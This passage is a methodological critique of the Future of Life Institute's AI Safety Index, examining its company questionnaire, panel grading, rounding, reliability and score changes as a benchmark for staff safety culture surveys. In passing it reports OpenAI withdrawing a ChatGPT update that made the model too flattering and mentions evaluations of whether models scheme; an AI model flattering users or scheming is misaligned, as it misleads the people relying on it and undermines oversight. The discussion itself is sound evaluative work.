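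It attributed the ratings of all three largely to the regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety. This makes the grades harder to use as a measure of culture. Credit for doing what the law requires is little evidence of what a company's staff believe, but withholding that credit may lead the panel to overlook a careful company that sees no need to write its own policy. In Existential Safety, the panel called deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

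Comparing companies within China avoids part of this difficulty. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek operate under the same national laws, so these can't easily explain why DeepSeek scored about 0.4 points lower than the other two. But three companies are far too few to test a survey on.

For Western companies, the institute gave the panel summaries of the EU's Code of Practice and of new laws in California, New York and Illinois. It described these as context and told panellists to rely on their own judgement. The amount of evidence still varied widely between companies. On policy engagement, Anthropic's entry covers its views on several bills and its $20 million donation to a group that supports AI safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have one sentence each, about helping to draft a national standard. Mistral also has one sentence, in which its chief executive calls European AI regulation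 workable.

### Mistral's reply

Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 edition, the first to include it. In an AFP story published by NDTV, the company responded that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI models. It explained to Axios that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them decide how to adapt and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. It also said it was risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

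Mistral has a point about some of the evidence. The institute asks, for example, whether a company can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A developer can do that with a model on its own servers, but it can't roll back copies that other people have downloaded or monitor how people use them.

But much of what Mistral lacked is unrelated to open weights. It could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and all of them scored higher. Open-weight developers should arguably be more careful before a release, since they can't take it back. Panellists in the first edition criticised Meta's open releases because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards.

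Mistral also did not use the institute's questionnaire to make its case to the panel. The questionnaire has a space for explaining how a company's circumstances differ, and Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about it.

A survey designer would want to know whether open-weight developers get lower grades than their culture warrants. All four companies named here finished in the bottom five, but three of them are Chinese and three didn't answer the questionnaire, so we can't tell from the grades whether openness affected them. Leaders decide how to release a model, so engineers at an open-weight company may be just as careful as engineers elsewhere.

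### The company questionnaire

The institute uses the questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record. The first version had 85 questions on seven topics, including cybersecurity and governance. Since Summer 2025 it has been much shorter and has focused on areas where companies disclose little. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute emailed the questionnaire to the companies on 20 April, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence.

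The latest version covers four topics:

- whistleblowing policies (16 questions)
- testing by outsiders before a model's release (7 questions)
- the use of new models inside the company (3 questions)
- safety practices, frameworks and teams (9 questions)

That makes 35, which matches the institute's description of its method. Its introduction for the companies gives the number as 34, and the headings in the appendix also add up to 34, because the heading on outside testing counts six questions when there are seven. The institute used the same headings in Winter 2025, so it probably forgot to update them after adding a question about how independent the outside testers are.

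Most questions are multiple choice with room for comments. Companies may skip any question, and several employees can work on the answers together. The institute asks companies not to include confidential information, because it publishes all the answers after grading.

One question is about how far a company has put its safety framework into practice. The table compares the answers with the panel's grades for Safety Frameworks.

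| Company | Its own description | Panel's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | B- |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | C- |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ |
| Z.ai | No official framework published yet | D- |

Google DeepMind gave the most favourable answer but got a lower grade than Anthropic and OpenAI. This is encouraging because it suggests the panel didn't simply reward companies for praising themselves. The answers are also hard to compare. A company with a modest framework can implement all of it more easily than one with an ambitious framework, and OpenAI may just have been stricter about what counts as finished.

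On another question, about preparations for an AI emergency, Z.ai ticked all five listed measures, including a live drill in the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. OpenAI wrote a longer answer and gave the example of withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Anthropic mainly referred the institute to its published documents. The institute later credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", probably because of Z.ai's answers, although the institute had no independent way to check them.

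Some questions hardly distinguish between companies. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section by reporting that nothing had changed since the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the strongest option when asked whether the people who handle whistleblowing reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. These answers may be accurate, but the panel can't use them to rank the three companies.

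The published answers also contain at least one apparent copying error. OpenAI's column repeats, word for word, Google DeepMind's answer about whether the released Gemini 3.1 Pro was the version that went through the final safety tests. If the panel received the same text, it had no usable answer from OpenAI to that question.

### One official answer and many anonymous ones

Like a safety culture survey, the institute's questionnaire has multiple-choice questions on whistleblowing and safety practices. But a safety culture survey collects anonymous answers from hundreds of employees, while the institute gets one official response from each company, written by someone who knows that journalists and competitors will be able to read it.

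For some facts, the company's official answer is better than a survey of its staff. The legal department knows whether the whistleblowing policy covers contractors, whereas most engineers would have to guess. But the legal department can't speak for an engineer who is afraid to use the policy. On the question about investigating senior managers, a survey would ask staff whether they believe the company would investigate one.

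With many answers, the designers can also estimate random error. If 400 randomly chosen engineers respond and 60% say they would feel safe reporting a senior manager, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The designers can also compare teams, and might find that 80% of safety researchers agree but only 40% of product engineers do, a difference that a single official answer would not show. However, a large sample does not prevent dishonest answers. If staff doubt that the survey is anonymous, most of the 400 may give the answer least likely to get them into trouble.

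The questionnaire could also make the grades less independent of the staff survey. The same team may answer the questionnaire and run the survey, and it could paste flattering survey results into the space for additional information. To prevent this, researchers would have to withhold the survey results from both the company's leaders and the institute until the panel had finished grading.

### Who has answered

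The table shows which companies gave substantial answers in each edition.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only referred to public sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only referred to public sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Only referred to public sources | No | No | Yes |
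| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No |

Participation rose from two of six companies to three of seven, and then to five of eight in the Winter 2025 edition, a figure Fortune (2025) also reported. Cumming presented this as the first time that five leading companies had taken part. Of the five, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not answered before. In Summer 2026, five of nine companies took part.

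Tegmark told Axios that the rise in participation since the first edition "shows that they care". It shows that more companies care about the index, but they may be answering either to improve their practices or because they think silence looks bad when the press reports the grades. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have never answered the index's questions, so the panel has had only public material on them, and they are among the companies about which the least is known.

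### Cooperation as part of the grade

Answering the questionnaire also affects the grade directly. In the first edition, the institute lowered a company's Transparency & Communication grade by one step if the company didn't engage. One step is about 0.3 points in one of six domains, so the penalty lowered the overall score by about 0.05 points. The institute told the panel about the penalty so that nobody would apply it twice.

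The institute has since replaced the penalty with an indicator, which was one of ten under Information Sharing in Summer 2026. If all ten counted equally, going from an F to an A on this indicator would add 4/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. That is a small gain, but it is larger than the 0.01 points separating Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, which ranked lower. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, so credit for cooperating with the institute may have put Z.ai ahead.

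The indirect effect may be larger, because the institute also uses the answers as evidence for other indicators. For example, Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy score rose after the company answered. xAI stopped answering in Summer 2026, and its score on the same indicator was less than half what it had been a year earlier. xAI may have weakened its protections, but the missing information alone could also have lowered its score.

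Whether a company answered the questionnaire may not explain a change in its overall grade, because other things changed too. Meta answered for the first time in Summer 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, but it also published a more detailed safety framework and ran more internal and external tests. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. It also got an F for Current Harms after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of minors, a subject that the questionnaire doesn't cover. A change of attitude among a company's leaders could also affect both its safety work and its willingness to answer, without either causing the other.

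Among the other companies, answering doesn't consistently go with higher grades either. Anthropic came first in Summer 2025 without answering, and Z.ai has answered every time but never got above a D. To measure how much the answers affect the grades, the institute could give some panellists the grading sheets with a company's answers and others the same sheets without them, and compare the grades.

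## How the panel turns evidence into grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to the seven panellists the same day. The grading sheets fill 85 pages of the published report and cover nine companies on 37 indicators. The panel used these entries, more than 300 in all, to give 54 domain grades, six for each company.

### From the sheets to a score

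The grading has four steps:

1. Each panellist reads the sheets for the domains that match their expertise.
2. The panellist gives every company one letter grade for the domain as a whole, and can add comments and recommendations.
3. The institute converts the letters into numbers and averages them, which gives each company a score for that domain.
4. The institute averages the six domain scores, with equal weight, to get the overall score.

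Suppose four panellists give a company's governance grades of D+, C, C+ and B. On the institute's scale these are worth 1.3, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.0, so the domain score is their average, 2.15.

The institute doesn't publish who graded which domain. In the first edition, it chose one group of panellists for Existential Safety and another for Current Harms. It invited everyone to grade the other four domains, though some kept to the subjects they knew best. At least four people graded each domain, according to the Future of Life Institute's December 2024 report. The institute gives no minimum in its account of the Summer 2026 method. The overall score is therefore closer to the average verdict of six small panels that share some members than to the average opinion of seven people about a company.

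In the first edition, the institute also encouraged panellists to bring in "additional insights". This can improve the grades, because experts hear things that never appear in public documents. But the published sheets may not contain everything behind a grade. The grades could also be less independent of a staff survey, because a panellist might hear about the survey results from a friend at the company, and nothing in the procedure would prevent those results from influencing the grade.

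The institute considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, since large companies at the frontier should arguably meet the highest standards. It dropped the idea for simplicity and reported that the ranking would have been the same either way.

### Weights that each panellist chooses

Each panellist decides how much each indicator counts within a domain, so panellists can agree about all the evidence and still give different grades. For example, every panellist might give a company a B for its legal structure, a C for publishing its whistleblowing policy, a C for the quality of that policy and an F for its reporting culture. A panellist who puts most of the weight on reporting culture would then give the company a lower domain grade than one who weights all four indicators equally.

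A panellist who cares most about what happens to employees who speak up might give reporting culture 50% of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other indicators, for a grade of 1.17, roughly a D. Another panellist who thinks most of the known cases are ordinary employment disputes might give reporting culture 10% and each of the other indicators 30%, for a grade of 2.1, roughly a C. A survey designer would prefer the D, but the published score is the average of the two.

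Panellists can also apply an indicator to one company and not to another. For example, xAI has committed to deploying AI in the military "without ideological constraints". But the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They may have counted it against other companies without writing it down. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the tension between giving experts this freedom and keeping the grades consistent.

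### What the letters mean

Each domain has a grading scale, which gives panellists a shared definition of each letter grade. In the Future of Life Institute's scale for Risk Assessment, a D means "fragmented assessments; weak validity and elicitation; no external review; serious harms poorly controlled". "Validity" is how well a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, and "elicitation" is the effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities during testing. The table paraphrases the whole scale.

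| Grade | Assessments | Outside review | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete and state of the art, with valid tests that others could repeat | Yes, by independent experts | The model couldn't cause any |
| B | Solid, with valid tests and real effort at elicitation | Some | Kept well in check |
| C | Incomplete, with tests of varying quality | Very little | Mostly kept in check |
| D | Patchy, with poor tests | None | Barely kept in check |
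| F | Nothing believable | Not mentioned | Not kept in check |

The institute calls these absolute standards. Panellists don't grade on a curve, so all nine companies could get an F, or an A. This is useful in a criterion, since a company's grade shouldn't rise just because its rivals get worse. The standards can still change over time, because the state of the art is more demanding in 2026 than it was in 2024.

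Each letter grade also combines three things that don't always go together. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of whether its models scheme or can do AI research on their own, which seems to fit a B. But reviewers also noted that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", which seems closer to a C or a D. Panellists have to decide for themselves which description matters more, and here their grades averaged C+.

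Some companies may be unable to earn an A however carefully their staff work, because an A requires a model with no serious potential for harm. A model that knows enough biology to help a skilled researcher could probably help a dangerous one too.

### Rounding

The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point system in every edition. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The Summer 2026 web page lists only the values for whole letters, which can confuse readers who try to work out where a C+ begins.

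The institute appears to round down when it converts scores back into letters. The table compares the published Summer 2026 grades with the nearest grade on the scale.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- (2.7) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ (2.3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C (2.0) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ (1.3) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D (1.0) |
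| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D (1.0) |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- (0.7) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- (0.7) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F (0) |

Six of the nine companies would have a higher letter grade if the institute rounded to the nearest one. One of the edition's main findings was that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, which the institute presented as a sign that inadequate safety is a global problem. With ordinary rounding, only Mistral would have failed.

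Rounding down is a legitimate convention. The Future of Life Institute calls its values "grade boundaries", which suggests that 2.7 is the minimum for a B-. All the overall scores from December 2024, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 fit this reading, as do the domain scores in the institute's first report. In that report, OpenAI's 1.68 for Current Harms was 0.02 points short of a C- and became a D+.

The convention makes it easier for a company to drop a grade than to gain one. If six of seven panellists give a C+ and the seventh gives a C, the average is 2.26 and the company gets a C. If the seventh gives an A+ instead, the average is 2.59 and the company still gets a C+.

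Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI scored 2.31 in Winter 2025, so a loss of 0.03 points lowered its grade from a C+, and the new scorecard marks the drop with an arrow. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 points but has no arrow because its grade was already a D-.

Survey designers should therefore use the numbers where they can. This is easy for the overall score, but for the domains the institute published numbers in December 2024 and only letters in Summer 2026. The letters don't distinguish between four of the nine companies in Governance & Accountability, the domain closest to safety culture. All four got an F, which could mean an average anywhere from 0 to just under 0.7.

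Grades are also safer to copy from the tables than from the text. In the results section of its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, but the tables list it as a C. The C+ may be left over from the previous edition. The institute also writes, both there and in its two-page summary, that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety. This is true but misleading, since the best grade in the table is a D+.

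### How closely the panellists agree

The Future of Life Institute keeps each panellist's grades confidential. This lets panellists be frank about companies they may later have to work with, but it prevents outsiders from checking how closely the panellists agree. The scorecards give average grades without a range or other measure of spread, and no edition seems to report a figure for inter-rater reliability.

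A few of the published numbers do contain clues. In December 2024, xAI scored exactly 0 for Risk Assessment, which is possible only if every panellist gave it an F. Mistral's Summer 2026 grades, on the other hand, must hide some disagreement:

- Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2.
- It got a D- for Information Sharing, so that score was below 1.0. The other five domains, all marked F, must then add up to at least 0.95.
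- If every panellist had given an F in all five, they would add up to 0.
- A domain marked F can contribute at most just under 0.7, so at least two of the five had scores above 0.

A score between 0 and 0.7 requires at least one F and at least one higher grade. Panellists therefore disagreed in at least two domains about whether Mistral deserved an F.

The size of such disagreements is unknown, but a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. The four grades in the earlier example (D+, C, C+ and B) have a standard deviation, a common measure of spread, of about 0.7. Suppose that four panellists grade every domain and that their grades always spread this much. The standard error is roughly how far their average would typically be from that of a very large group of similar experts. For one domain it is

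0.7 / √4 = 0.35

If the errors in the six domains are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard error of the overall score is 0.35 / √6, or about 0.14. If the same lenient or strict people grade all six domains, the errors don't cancel, and the standard error can be as high as 0.35. Most adjacent grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so in the worst case a typical error is about as large as one grade step.

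How a strict panellist affects a comparison between companies depends on why they are strict. In the Winter 2025 edition, the panellist Stuart Russell said he wanted proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control over AI to one in a hundred million. Someone who applies a standard like that to every company will lower all the scores without changing their order. A panellist who trusts one company more than another, and lets this influence every domain, does more harm to the comparison.

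The next table shows how reliable the gaps between companies would be under these invented assumptions, if each company's error were independent of the others. The standard error of a gap would then be about 0.20 in the favourable case and 0.49 in the unfavourable one. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real.

| Companies compared | Gap in points | Standard errors, favourable case | Standard errors, unfavourable case |
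|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic and Mistral | 2.33 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

In both cases, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is reliable, but the order of the top three is not. Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud is meaningless in either case.

Reliability can also be expressed as a single number:

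reliability = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the scores)

The nine overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.85. With the invented errors, their reliability would be 0.97 in the favourable case and 0.83 in the unfavourable one. Both are good, because the companies' scores differ so much. But the standard deviation among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is only 0.33. For these three alone, reliability would be 0.81 in the favourable case and zero in the unfavourable one, where the errors are larger than the differences between their scores. Researchers who could survey staff only at these three leaders might therefore be comparing their results mostly with noise in the index scores.

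All of this depends on the assumed 0.7. The institute could replace it with a real figure by publishing the standard deviation for each domain, without naming who gave which grade. Even perfect agreement would not prove the grades right, because the panellists read the same sheets, and an important fact missing from them could mislead everyone in the same direction.

### The people on the panel

Most panellists are professors who work on AI. The Summer 2026 panel had five of them:

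- Stuart Russell of Berkeley
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj of the business school HEC Montréal
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China

The other two were Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of technology at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

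Trager was the only newcomer. Jessica Newman of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT sat on the Winter 2025 panel but did not return. Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who graded the first edition, had left by Winter 2025.

Six of the seven therefore had recent practice with the same scales, which should make the grades more consistent. But if one of four graders in a domain is replaced by someone who grades a full letter lower, every company's score in that domain drops by 0.25 points.

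None of the panellists' published biographies mentions research on safety culture or on how employees behave at work, though Trager's work on institutional design comes fairly close. A specialist in aviation or hospital safety might notice things in a company's incident reports that a machine-learning professor would miss. Only one panellist works in China, although three of the nine companies are Chinese. The institute concedes that the panel can't cover every relevant field and that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

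### Advocacy and bias

Critics could object that the institute is not a neutral examiner. Its president, Tegmark, invited the first panel and also speaks for its campaigns. When the Summer 2026 grades came out, he said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. On 8 June, five days after the panellists received the sheets and when some may still have been grading, the institute published a statement on Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI. The extract under Hardin's press release includes a warning of "a runaway to superintelligence".

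Several panellists have taken public positions too. Revanur leads an advocacy group. Krueger founded another, Evitable, and initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. He called the companies' lack of strategy "horrifying" in 2024 and their lack of progress "scandalous" in 2026.

The choice of indicators raises a similar concern. Companies get credit for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute itself organised. However, this indicator makes up only a sixtieth of the overall score if all indicators in the domain count equally.

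The Existential Safety domain counts ten times as much. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risks, but says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for them urgent. Mistral's leaders, who have played down these risks, could reasonably complain that a sixth of the grade depends on sharing the institute's outlook.

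But this can't explain which companies are at the top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have better letter grades than all the others in each of the six domains, so they would still be the top three if the institute dropped Existential Safety or changed the domain weights in any other way.

Anthropic came first, and its public warnings are the closest to the panel's own, but the panel still criticised its military work. One reviewer also wrote that the company's retreat from earlier commitments had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

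The institute has other good replies. It names the panellists, so readers can judge their affiliations. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it favoured academics over people from industry for the first edition. The panellists are volunteers. Their biographies disclose some past ties, such as Kasirzadeh's time as a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. Because the institute publishes the grading sheets, a company that considers its grade unfair can point to the evidence it thinks the panel misjudged.

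These replies address financial interests better than convictions. A panellist with no money at stake can still favour a company whose staff share their fears about AI. Those employees' answers to a safety culture survey may also reflect their fears more than their daily habits. The grade and the survey would then agree partly because the panel and the staff share a worldview, even if the staff cut corners before a launch as much as staff at other companies do. To test for this, researchers could give the published sheets to experts who are less worried about AI catastrophe and see whether they rank the companies differently.

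### A more structured way to grade

Grading can also leave less to each expert's discretion. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria for judging companies' frameworks, including credibility, robustness and external scrutiny. They divided these into 21 indicators and suggested grading each criterion from A to F. The three worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose publications helped to shape the Safety Frameworks domain in the index's first edition.

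If one panellist gave a framework a B and another gave it a D, separate grades would show readers whether they disagreed about its credibility or about outside scrutiny. With a single grade for the whole domain, even the institute may have to guess the reason from the comments. Alaga and colleagues also suggested the Delphi method, in which experts grade independently, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This tends to bring grades closer together, though some people may just be giving in to the majority.

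A fixed rubric is also limited as a measure of culture because it covers only what its designers anticipated. The institute uses such a rubric to score whistleblowing policies, and Meta's non-disparagement agreement hardly affected the company's score. The panellists, however, were free to take Meta's conduct into account.

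## Grades across the four editions

A company's habits and values probably don't change much in six months. If the grades measure them, a company's score should stay about the same between editions unless something important has happened there. The table lists all thirty overall scores the Future of Life Institute has published since December 2024, with letter grades in brackets.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
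|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
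| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic's last three scores are within 0.03 points of each other. OpenAI's latest drop was also only 0.03 points, but it lowered the company's grade from a C+ to a C because the institute rounds down. The scores lower in the table vary much more. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in under five months and then fell by more than half.

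### Two groups

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the order of the companies is in two editions. It is 1 if the order is identical, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. Eight companies appear in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Among these eight, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai kept their places, while xAI fell three places, DeepSeek fell one, and Meta and Alibaba Cloud each rose two. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79.

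That fairly high correlation comes mostly from the top three companies. For the other five, the same sum of 18 gives a correlation of 1 − 108/120, or 0.10. A random ordering of the five would match their old order at least that well almost half the time.

Near-ties partly explain the changes in rank. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated the five companies, so small changes could reorder them. But by Summer 2026 they were 0.85 points apart, and their earlier scores were almost no help in predicting which would rise or fall.

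Across all eight companies, the correlation between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 scores is 0.96, higher than the correlation between the ranks. But most of the information is in which three companies led in Winter 2025. Replacing the Winter 2025 scores with just two values, a higher one for those three and a lower one for the other five, still gives a correlation of 0.93 with the Summer 2026 scores.

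The order of the lower-ranked companies is sometimes more stable than this. Between Summer and Winter 2025, the rank correlation was 0.96 for all seven companies and 0.80 for the four below the top three. Between the first two editions, the correlation was 0.77 for all six companies, but Z.ai fell from best to worst of the bottom three.

The gap between the two groups has lasted through every edition. Among the six companies graded in all four editions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led Meta, xAI and Z.ai by an average of 0.83 points in December 2024. Their lead grew to 1.20, 1.22 and 1.37 points in the next three editions.

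### The rise of the three leaders

The three leaders made most of their gains in 2025. Between the first edition and Winter 2025, OpenAI gained 0.99 points, Anthropic 0.54 and Google DeepMind 0.53.

The Summer 2025 report said that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made meaningful efforts to test whether their models posed large-scale risks. The panel praised Anthropic for running the only trial of bioterrorism risk with human participants, and both Anthropic and OpenAI for testing versions of their models without safety guardrails. It also credited OpenAI for describing in detail how its models should behave and for reporting regularly on misuse.

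These reasons better explain why the three were ahead of the others than why their scores rose. The institute thought the leaders had improved their model cards (the technical reports on their models) only "marginally". Much of the rise came from a single domain, which the institute renamed from Transparency & Communication to Information Sharing in the second edition, with a revised list of indicators. In this domain, Anthropic went from a D+ to an A-, OpenAI from a D- to a B and Google DeepMind from a D to a B.

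Without this domain, Google DeepMind's average falls from at least 1.60 to 1.51 between the first two editions, while OpenAI's still rises by about half a point and Anthropic's by less than a quarter of a point. The institute had changed what it counted as openness, though the companies may well have also become more open in those seven months.

The next increase came mostly from other domains. In Winter 2025 the Risk Assessment scores of all three leaders rose, by 0.68 points for Anthropic, 0.80 for OpenAI and 0.88 for Google DeepMind. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers liked some of the companies' internal experiments and their efforts to bring out the models' dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's increase is still surprising, because its latest tests left out the kind of human trial that the panel had praised in July. The institute listed the missing trial as a deterioration,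 yet Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade rose from a C+ to a B.

Anthropic's overall score hardly changed between these two editions (2.64 and 2.67) because larger changes in its domain scores offset each other. It gained 0.68 in Risk Assessment and 0.50 in Safety Frameworks, but lost 0.88 in Governance & Accountability and 0.37 in Current Harms.

### Meta's climb and xAI's fall

Meta is the only company whose score has risen in every edition. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a fuller safety framework, extra testing, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after its leadership changed, which is about as close as they come to describing a change in culture.

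Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in Summer 2026 because xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all fell below 0.9. Meta's score also rose from 1.10, but the company would have come fourth without that increase. Its grade for Current Harms dropped from a D+ to a D-. One reviewer mentioned its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

xAI went the other way, from fourth place to seventh, losing 0.52 points. The best-known reason is the scandal over Grok's sexualised images of minors. But that belongs under Current Harms, where xAI had scored only 0.57 in Winter 2025, already an F. Even a fall to zero there would have cost it less than 0.1 points overall.

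Most of the loss must have come from other domains. Information Sharing fell from a C to a D, and Governance & Accountability from a D to an F. Reviewers criticised xAI for its silence on most policy questions and for a framework that doesn't establish who makes decisions. They also found "gaping holes" in its risk testing. The institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team". Some of these findings are signs of a weak safety culture, but xAI had also stopped answering the company questionnaire, so the panel knew less about it than before.

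### DeepSeek's rise and fall

DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to explain as changes in culture. The table breaks them down by domain, with only letters for Summer 2026.

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1.00 | F |
| Current Harms | 0.85 | 1.67 | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 0.55 | F |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | F |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.35 | 1.14 | F |
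| Information Sharing | 0 | 1.74 | D- |

In Winter 2025, the institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI and that the company had contributed to standards for managing those risks. Both improvements could have helped its Information Sharing score, which accounts for almost half of the overall rise.

They are less convincing as reasons for the higher Risk Assessment score. The panel assessed the same flagship model, R1, in both editions. In Summer 2025 every panellist who graded this domain gave DeepSeek an F. In Winter 2025 the average was a D, although the institute was still urging the company to run and publish basic evaluations.

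The panel's evidence had changed, however. The Summer 2025 grading sheets already included notes on Chinese AI regulation, but the Winter 2025 sheets covered it more systematically. In that edition, reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices required by law, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Several of the binding rules dated from 2022 and 2023, so DeepSeek may have received credit for practices it already followed when it got its first F.

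The Future of Life Institute kept the fuller explanation in Summer 2026, so that explanation can't be why DeepSeek's score fell again. The institute gives some reasons for the lower grades. DeepSeek did much worse than most other companies on safety benchmarks and gave the panel little or nothing to assess on risk. It still had no safety framework, but that was also true in Winter 2025.

DeepSeek's governance grade is especially relevant to a staff survey. It fell from a D+ to a D and then to an F, although the institute gave the company's whistleblowing policy a zero in both 2025 and 2026 and found no public reports of retaliation in the latest edition. The lower grades probably reflect how panellists interpreted the lack of evidence more than anything that happened to DeepSeek's staff.

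### The retreat from pause commitments

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose in the same edition in which reviewers criticised the company for weakening its framework. By Summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises in earlier versions of their frameworks to pause development if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds.

Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitment. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The four companies' grades for Safety Frameworks did not fall together, though:

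| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.65 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.55 (C+) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.45 (C+) | C |
| Meta | 1.62 (D+) | C- |

Anthropic's improvement may be tiny, since a B- starts at 2.7 and a gain of 0.05 points would have been enough to reach it. But its grade didn't fall, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

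There are at least three possible explanations. One is that the panel may never have given much credit for such a vague promise, so dropping it would not have lowered the grade much. In Summer 2025, reviewers had already complained that no company had named concrete pause triggers that outsiders could check, or a reliable way to enforce a pause.

The promise is also only one part of a long document. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited it with naming an officer responsible for it and providing for outside reviews. If a panellist weighted the four indicators equally and lowered one by a full letter because of the pause, raising each of the other three by a third of a letter would cancel that out.

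Finally, the reviewer who complained may have given a low grade that the other panellists' grades outweighed. Outsiders can't check this because the individual grades are confidential.

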